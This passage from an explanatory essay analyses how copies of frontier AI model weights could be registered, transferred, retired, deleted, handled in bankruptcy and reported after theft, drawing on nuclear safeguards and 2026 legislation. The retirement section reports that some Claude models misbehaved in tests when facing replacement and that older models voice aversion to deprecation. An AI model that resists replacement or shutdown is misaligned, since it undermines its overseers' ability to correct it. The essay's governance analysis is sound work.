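A company can record an event in its own register within minutes, including details it would not want to share, such as the exact disk. But outsiders cannot tell whether it left something out, and a company that has lost a copy has a reason to hide the loss. A also depends on B and D to report their own copies honestly.

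Outside auditors could reduce this weakness. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors' work included custody, they could check a sample of register entries against the disks and network logs.

#### A national regulator keeps one

A regulator can compare reports from A, B and D, and notice when two companies each name the other as the custodian of a copy. Its records would survive A's bankruptcy. In an emergency like the one in June 2026, they would also show the Commerce Department that it had to write to D as well as A.

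The main objection to a register is that one burglary could reveal the location of every copy in the country, along with the names of the defenders who use them. The regulator can limit the damage by collecting less. The IAEA agreements let a country show inspectors its most sensitive design information on site, without sending it to the agency. A regulator could likewise record only the version, the custodian and the number of copies, while the company kept the list of sites and disks on its premises for inspectors to read. A thief would still learn that D has a copy, which is a good reason to keep even the short list offline.

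The same agreements let a country take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, but the country must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. As a similar compromise for military AI systems, a defence ministry could register how many copies of which version it holds on classified networks without giving their locations.

Any exemption for small AI developers should depend on what their models can do, so that developers of ordinary models need not register at all. Nuclear rules make allowances for small quantities. A country can ask the IAEA to exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium in total, and a site with little material gets at most one routine inspection a year. These rules work because a small quantity of nuclear material limits what someone can do with it. Holding only one copy of a model is not a similar limit, because the holder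 can make 50 more within a day. A small company that holds a controlled model would therefore still have to register, but a one-page form and free software would keep the burden reasonable.

#### Countries share one

When a copy crosses a border, neither country can confirm from its own records both that it was sent and that it arrived. Rivals have shared this sort of information before. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* records that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States volunteered in 1974 to report their nuclear exports and imports, and France wrote to the agency in 1984 about doing the same.

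Shared reports do not always agree. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) found that the IAEA received about 500,000 reports of transfers a year. The agency's software could automatically match about 95 per cent of domestic transfers but only 25 per cent of foreign ones. Staff had to examine the rest, and some mismatches stayed open for years or decades.

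Transfers of controlled models are rare enough that people could check every mismatch by hand. The larger obstacle is secrecy, since few governments would tell a rival which of their defenders hold which models. A register shared among allies and limited to copies that cross a border is more realistic than a worldwide one.

#### A log that shows tampering

A tamper-evident log is a way of storing records, so any of the other registers could use one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source version for companies that train and run language models. Every entry includes a time, the person or system responsible, the kind of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The software computes a hash of each entry together with the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters an entry,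 its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

The software records human decisions alongside technical events. A manager can enter an approval, a temporary exception to a rule, or a formal statement about a licence. An organisation could require an approval before a completed deployment can be recorded. A custody register could apply the same rule to copying, but it would need an extra field because these identifiers do not distinguish one copy from another.

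A chain of hashes is weak protection if one company holds the only log. The log's administrator could change an old entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures and storing proof of the log's state with an outside service. Every evening, A could also send the latest hash to B, D and the regulator. If anyone later rewrote the entries, the log would no longer match the hash the others had received.

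Their design also lets a company keep an entry private while publishing a signed pointer to it, with a few harmless details such as the version's hash. An auditor can check that two companies' entries refer to the same event without seeing the rest of either log. But no log can show that an entry was true when it was made, or that every copy was entered.

A blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain jointly, probably adds little here. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues built one for nuclear transfers using simulated data (*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, 2019). They expected three benefits: quicker detection of missing material, a score for how well two reports match, and a permanent record of the agency's own matching. They say ordinary workflow software could provide the first two. The prototype's coding environment also did not let two users work independently on the same ledger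 from different computers.

The best arrangement for A combines several of these. Each custodian would keep its own detailed log and send the regulator a short summary and a daily hash. A custodian could read its own entries and both parties' entries for any transfer it took part in, while the public would see at most the totals. Software would compare the sender's and recipient's reports on the day of a transfer. Inspectors would count the disks twice a year, sometimes unannounced, as some IAEA inspections are.

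### What the law requires in 2026

EU law requires many documents but no running list of copies. Article 12 of the AI Act, which Ojewale and colleagues cite as a reason for audit trails, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that regulators can check how they operated. Those logs could help explain what D's system did, but they are not meant to show how many copies D has. The disclosure statement that New York will require after a change of ownership is closer to a register entry, though the requirement applies only to large developers.

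Congress is considering three serious proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so New York's statement would probably survive.

#### The FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the original bill's sponsors. Trahan has since published a revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a developer by who trained the model, as California does, so it would leave the same doubts about a buyer of finished weights as state law does.

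Several of its provisions are still relevant to custody. Large developers must explain how they protect unpublished weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". A company can hardly do that without deciding who may authorise transfers and keeping some record of them. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody takes them.

The July bill also treats some changes in how a developer deploys a model as substantial modifications, which require a disclosure if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. One of its examples is releasing a model's weights, which most naturally means publishing them. A's delivery of a copy to D might also qualify, so a careful developer would make the disclosure.

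A change of control can also bring new duties indirectly. A developer is large if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The bill applies this test on the first day of every month. Suppose A has spent $700 million and C's parent $400 million. After the sale, the parent would control A through C and therefore be A's affiliate. A would become large on the first of the following month. It would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework, or until a year after the law's enactment if that was later.

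According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, large developers would also have to register, while smaller ones would only have to provide transparency and incident reports. This reduces the burden on small developers, but the register would omit custodians that don't develop models. D, for example, holds a copy but trained nothing, so it would not be listed.

#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

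Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The bill's effect on C would depend largely on whether a private sale of weights counted as a release. If it did, the regulator could examine the buyer before the handover. A regulator that later withdrew approval would still need a list of who held copies to know whom to contact.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. If custody were part of their job, these evaluators could check a register far more often than visiting inspectors could. However, they would be at A, and the copies hardest to check are at B and D.

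### Matching records from two countries

Suppose the United States registered every copy that belongs to an American company, and the EU registered every copy on its territory. The American register would list all 14 of A's copies, and the European one would list the three in Ireland. Adding the totals gives 17, three more than exist. It is more dangerous for a copy to be on neither register, which would happen if the country it left removed it from the register and the country it entered registered only companies that train models.

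The nuclear system has a similar problem. Countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, and Gilligan and colleagues found that a sender may report a transfer that the recipient does not. Neither country has broken a rule, but the agency has a report from only one of them.

The remedy is to record facts separately from legal roles. Both countries can agree on who owns a copy, who has the disk and who holds the keys, even if one law calls A the developer and the other calls C the provider. After C's purchase of A's assets, the two records for one of the Irish copies might look like this:

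| Field | American record | European record | Must they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer number | 2027-004 | 2027-004 | Yes |
| Version and copy | Hash 9f3c…e21a, copy 11 | Hash 9f3c…e21a, copy 11 | Yes |
| Owner | C's US subsidiary | C's US subsidiary | Yes |
| Holder of the disk | B | B | Yes |
| Holder of the keys | C's US subsidiary | C's US subsidiary | Yes |
| Legal role | A is the developer; C's position is uncertain | C acts as provider under the sale contract | No, but each country gives its reason |

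Gilligan and colleagues advise that, in nuclear reports, the recipient should first report the sender's figures and batch name, then submit any correction separately. This would prevent many mismatches. For A's model, the recipient would use the sender's transfer number and serial numbers even if its own system named things differently. Both countries should use the same codes for events and record times in one time zone. A handover at 5 p.m. in California is at 1 a.m. the next day in Ireland in winter, so local dates alone could make one transfer look like two.

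A cancelled transfer also needs an entry. One case at the workshop behind Gilligan and colleagues' advice involved a ship that broke down and returned with its cargo after the exporting country had reported the export. The equivalent for A would be a delivery that C rejected because a hash did not match. Both countries should then enter a cancellation under the original number, and A should account for the rejected disks.

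The sending country should keep a copy in its register until the receiving country confirms that someone there has accepted responsibility for it. If the receiving country's law does not cover the transfer, its regulator can reply that it will not register the copy, and the sending country then continues to list it. If there is no regulator, the sender should obtain a signed confirmation from the recipient. Nuclear exporters have three months to obtain a similar confirmation from the recipient country when the material will not be under IAEA safeguards there. For model weights, a mismatch between records that is not resolved within a week should lead to inspections of both the sender and the recipient.

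## Ending custody and handling losses

Custody of a copy can end in four ways: the developer retires the model, a licence runs out, the custodian goes bankrupt, or someone takes a copy or gains access without permission.

### Retiring a model

Developers retire models mainly because running them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, explains that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, so a developer that withdraws a model can choose whether to keep its weights.

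Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It will also interview each retiring model about its development and use, and store the answers. Its reasons included that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and that users and researchers lose access to models they value. Anthropic also thought that models might have interests that matter morally, though it called this the most speculative reason.

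In Claude's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, Anthropic makes an exception to preserving model weights for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its app can still use the model and others can request API access, but the company does not promise this for later models.

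The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the 2025 promises went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to labs withdrawing models from service at all, because many older Claude models express a strong aversion to it. Keeping the weights does not meet that objection. A model's statements about its own retirement are weak evidence of its interests, since Anthropic found that the context of an interview can bias the answers.

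A retired model can still do everything it could do before, so its weights need the same protection as they did in service, although they no longer earn money to pay for it. Deleting them removes the risk of theft, but A would then have nothing to compare with a suspected copy. A sensible compromise is to keep two encrypted copies offline in different buildings, along with the model's classifiers, and delete the rest.

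Retirement dates can also differ between hosts. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model works until its retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google does the same for its managed service, so a model that its developer has retired may still be running elsewhere. A's contract with B should give one date on which B stops serving the model and another by which B deletes its copies.

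### When a licence runs out

When D's licence ends, D has to stop using the model and return or destroy its copies. Returning the disks does little for A, which already has the weights, so the licence should require destruction. That requirement should cover backups, compressed versions, fine-tuned derivatives and keys as well as the running copy. Ordinary confidentiality agreements often let the recipient keep whatever remains in its routine backups. That exception does little harm when the information is a price list, but here it would leave D with a complete working model.

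D could stop the model on the last day of the licence and destroy everything within 14 days. A senior officer would then sign a certificate listing the serial number of each copy. If a lawsuit requires D to preserve evidence, D can give one encrypted copy to a third party until the case ends, while A holds the key.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

A cannot confirm D's certificate by inspecting D's disks, because an inspector can establish only that particular disks are empty, while the certificate covers every disk anywhere. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

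Barnett considers whether one government could convince another that it had deleted a dangerous model. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, which is an unintended leak such as a pattern in a chip's power use. A developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware. Someone might also have copied the weights out before monitoring began.

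D's case is easier, because D received one copy on a known date and trained nothing. A also needs only enough evidence for a commercial dispute, whereas a rival state would want much more. Three kinds of evidence would help.

Destroying the encryption key is the quickest way to end custody. If every stored copy is encrypted with one key, destroying it makes them all unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But this is weak evidence that D has lost access if D could have exported the key or saved a readable copy. In the invented case, D controls its own key, so A would have to trust D's account. If A had kept one share of a split key, it could have destroyed that share without D's help.

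Hardware logs can show which software decrypted the weights and when. If D's copy ran only inside an enclave whose approved software could not export the weights, the log is good evidence that nobody made a readable copy by ordinary means. It does not rule out a physical attack on the chip, which is in D's possession.

A's engineer can also watch D erase the disks and check their serial numbers against the register. Overwriting a solid-state drive can miss its spare storage areas, so D should use the drive's built-in erase command and then shred the drive.

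If D wants to keep a server, A can use a neater test, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small embedded devices. Suppose the server has 20 terabytes of storage. A fills all of it with random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks for a hash of that data combined with a number A has just chosen. A correct answer shows that the server still held all 20 terabytes of random data, which leaves no room for a 1-terabyte model. The engineer has to disconnect the server from other machines first, or one of them could store part of the data.

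Together, this evidence would show that the copies A knows about are gone, but it would not reveal a copy an employee secretly made two years earlier. The licence should therefore make a false certificate expensive. It could require D to pay a fixed sum for any undisclosed copy and let A inspect D's systems for two more years. Fingerprints unique to D's copy would make these terms easier to enforce.

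### When the custodian goes bankrupt

Suppose A runs out of money before C can buy it. In the US, A's managers normally stay in charge during a Chapter 11 reorganisation, while an independent trustee takes over in a Chapter 7 liquidation. In both cases the weights belong to the bankruptcy estate, and whoever runs the estate is supposed to get a good return for creditors. A lender that took the weights as security may have first claim on the money from their sale. B still has the disks but does not own the weights stored on them.

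The danger starts before any sale. If A cannot pay wages, the people who read the logs and hold the keys may leave within weeks, and B may stop running the safeguards if nobody pays its invoices.

Selling a bankrupt company's model weights requires notice to creditors and a judge's approval. Judges generally ask whether the sale has a sound business reason and whether the process was fair. The Bankruptcy Code does not specifically require them to consider what a buyer could do with a dangerous model. But other laws still apply. A foreign buyer may need CFIUS clearance or an export licence, and regulators can usually keep enforcing safety laws against the company.

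A bankruptcy trustee may also want to abandon an asset that costs more to guard than it would sell for. In Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A state could cite that ruling against a trustee who abandoned a disk of model weights, but it would need to identify a law that the abandonment violated.

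D would probably keep its copy. If the estate cancels a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) of the Code lets the licensee continue using what it has as long as it keeps paying. Weights probably qualify as a trade secret. The estate would not have to supply updates or warnings, so D would be running an unmaintained model.

#### What happened to 23andMe's data

The bankruptcy of 23andMe is a useful comparison because there is no well-known bankruptcy of a frontier AI developer. The genetic testing company filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that it could not sell genetic data without its customers' express consent. An independent ombudsman examined the privacy questions for the court.

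In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. The drug company Regeneron had earlier bid $256 million. TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their data, and to create a privacy advisory board. It also accepted limits on who could receive the genetic data in a later sale.

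The case shows that a sensitive asset can be sold in bankruptcy with conditions attached. But those conditions had legal support that conditions on model weights would lack. The Code restricts the sale of personal data when a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer, and it provides for an ombudsman. A's published safety framework has no comparable effect. The states could also speak for millions of identifiable customers, whereas the future victims of a misused model do not know who they are. And the judge did not have to choose between a safer buyer and a higher bidder, because the highest bidder accepted the conditions, but a judge selling A's weights might have to.

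#### Escrow, a backup custodian or deletion

A can plan for bankruptcy in three ways:

| | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A neutral agent holds a share of the key, and perhaps an encrypted copy, and releases them under written conditions | The weights keep their value for creditors | The agent can lock the model away but cannot run its safeguards |
| Named backup custodian | Another qualified organisation takes over the keys, logs and safeguards until a buyer is found | Somebody competent stays in charge | It needs paying, and may be a competitor |
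| Duty to delete | A destroys its copies and tells B to do the same | A thief has fewer copies to steal | Creditors lose the asset, nobody can prove the deletion, and D still has a copy |

The backup custodian is the best choice for a model that people are still using. It should control the keys but not own the weights, so the estate can still sell them to an acceptable buyer. A should pay about six months of the custodian's costs in advance, because it may be unable to pay once it is bankrupt. Escrow is enough for a retired model that only needs to stay locked. Deletion suits a model that no acceptable buyer could run safely, but creditors would probably fight it unless a law required it.

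A needs to make these arrangements while it is solvent. US courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that takes property from a company because it has gone bankrupt, so the handover should instead be triggered by a safety failure, such as a day with nobody on duty to watch the logs. Even then, the automatic stay, which freezes most action against a bankrupt company's property, might delay the handover until a judge allowed it. Lenders should agree to the plan when they make the loan, so they can account for it in the interest rate. Anthropic intends to preserve its weights after the company's end, and it would need a similar arrangement because its creditors might prefer to sell them.

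### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account, and the group was not using the model for cybersecurity.

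*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that the group included a contractor for Anthropic and still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It had seen no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also describes the investigation as ongoing, and the outcome does not appear to be public.

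The evidence that outsiders used the model is fairly strong, since reporters saw it working, but the evidence that they did no harm is weaker because it comes from a source close to the group. None of these reports shows that anyone copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. This is plausible and a good reason to count individual users as well as organisations. He also inferred that China must already have broken in, but this does not follow, because a contractor starts with access that a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain.

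A could reduce this risk by listing its vendors' staff in the register and comparing the list with actual log-ins every day.

### What to do first after a loss

The same order works for unauthorised access and for theft:

1. **Cut keys and access.** The custodian suspends the affected accounts, replaces administrator credentials and stops every transfer in progress. Staff should disconnect a compromised machine but leave it switched on, because its memory may show what the intruder did.
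2. **Identify the copies.** Staff count the registered copies, then search the network logs for an unregistered one.
3. **Warn hosts and authorities.** Other custodians can check for the same intrusion, and the police can ask a hosting company to preserve a server before its owner wipes it.
4. **Decide who pays.** Each company should pay for its own emergency work at first and reserve the right to recover the money, so that an argument about blame does not delay the first three steps.

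The second step may never be complete. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to intervene if a stolen model has reached only a small group, but that it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had passed it on. A should therefore also reduce what the thief can do with the model. For example, A could use its own restricted version to look for flaws in widely used software and report any it finds to the people who can fix them.

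### Thefts that nobody has to report

The amended RAISE Act does not require a New York developer to report a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. It counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Using a hosted model without permission, as the Mythos group did, may not count even if someone is hurt, because it is not access to the weights.

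A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. Even if A knew that a thief was about to use its model against a hospital, the theft would not qualify as one until someone was hurt.

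Financial damage is not enough either, unless it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so a $2 billion attack in which a thief directed the model could fall outside the definition.

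The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader, covering theft of the weights and unauthorised use of the model if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The narrower test spares developers from reporting every minor case of unauthorised access by an employee. But a duty to report only when an outsider has probably obtained the weights would do that too, and would still give the authorities time to act before anyone was hurt.

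| | Does theft count before anyone is harmed? | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No | The frontier developer | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent danger |
| California's SB 53 | No, the wording is the same | The frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Not clearly, because the definition depends on serious harm | The provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
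| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes | Providers that have signed the code | 5 days for a first report |

The EU comes closest to a duty to report the theft itself. Its code of practice counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, though companies can decline to sign the code and show that they comply with the Act another way. The EU's definition of harm is also wider than the American ones, since it includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also goes further than New York's law.

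None of these duties clearly falls on a licensee. D would not be a frontier developer or, normally, a provider, so if someone stole its copy, the regulator would depend on D telling A. In New York, members of the public may also report critical safety incidents. The state keeps the reports out of public records and will publish anonymised totals from 2028, so confidentiality is not a strong argument against a wider duty.

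### A copy goes missing between A and C

In the earlier example of the sale of A's assets, two couriers carry encrypted disks to C on 22 February 2027. Here, the case containing the disks does not arrive. All times are in California time, and the deadlines within the first day are proposals.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 22 February, 16:45 | The couriers are due at C. Nobody arrives or answers the telephone. |
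| 17:00 | C calls A's incident contact. Both companies lock their shares of the key and stop all other transfers. |
| 17:15 | A calls the police and the courier company. One named manager at A takes charge. |
| 17:45 | A destroys its share and every record of the full key, which should make the missing disks unreadable. |
| 18:30 | While checking the server that packed the files, A finds a readable copy that staff should have deleted that morning. |
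| 19:15 | The network logs show that 540 gigabytes left this server for an unknown address at 13:20. |
| 19:20 | A disconnects the server, leaves it running, and replaces every administrator credential used on it. |
| 19:45 | A warns C, B and D. B searches its own systems for the same address and for unexplained jobs large enough to run the model. |
| 20:15 | A calls the FBI and the Commerce Department. The police ask the company that hosts the unknown address to preserve its data. |
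| 23 February, 09:00 | A, B and D finish counting their registered copies. A starts testing what someone could do with the stolen data. |
| 23 February, 16:45 | A has sent C a written account within 24 hours. Vetted defenders start a joint search for flaws to repair. |
| 25 February | A writes to the New York and California authorities, although neither state requires a report yet. |
| 27 February | If A has signed the EU code, its first report to the AI Office is due. |

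At 17:45 the loss looks minor because the disks are encrypted, the key is gone, and A can send another set the next day. The discovery at 19:15 makes it serious, because 540 gigabytes is slightly more than a complete copy of the model at 4 bits per weight. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer took about seven minutes, and it happened more than three hours before anyone noticed that the couriers were late.

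The intruder may also have taken the transfer key from the packing server, so A can no longer assume that the missing disks are unreadable. The police should treat the two losses as possibly connected. A found the larger theft only because it kept investigating after it destroyed its share.

A pays for the response, because C has not signed the handover record. The courier company's insurance may cover the disks, but probably not a theft from A's own server. C can ask for a lower price or withdraw if the contract allows it, since somebody else probably has the model now.

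If A had discovered the theft a week after C signed, C would have had to act first, because by then it would have controlled the keys and employed the staff. C could then have claimed its costs from A, since the logs show that the theft happened before the handover. That claim would be worth little if A had already distributed the purchase price to its shareholders, so C should keep part of the price in escrow for at least a year.
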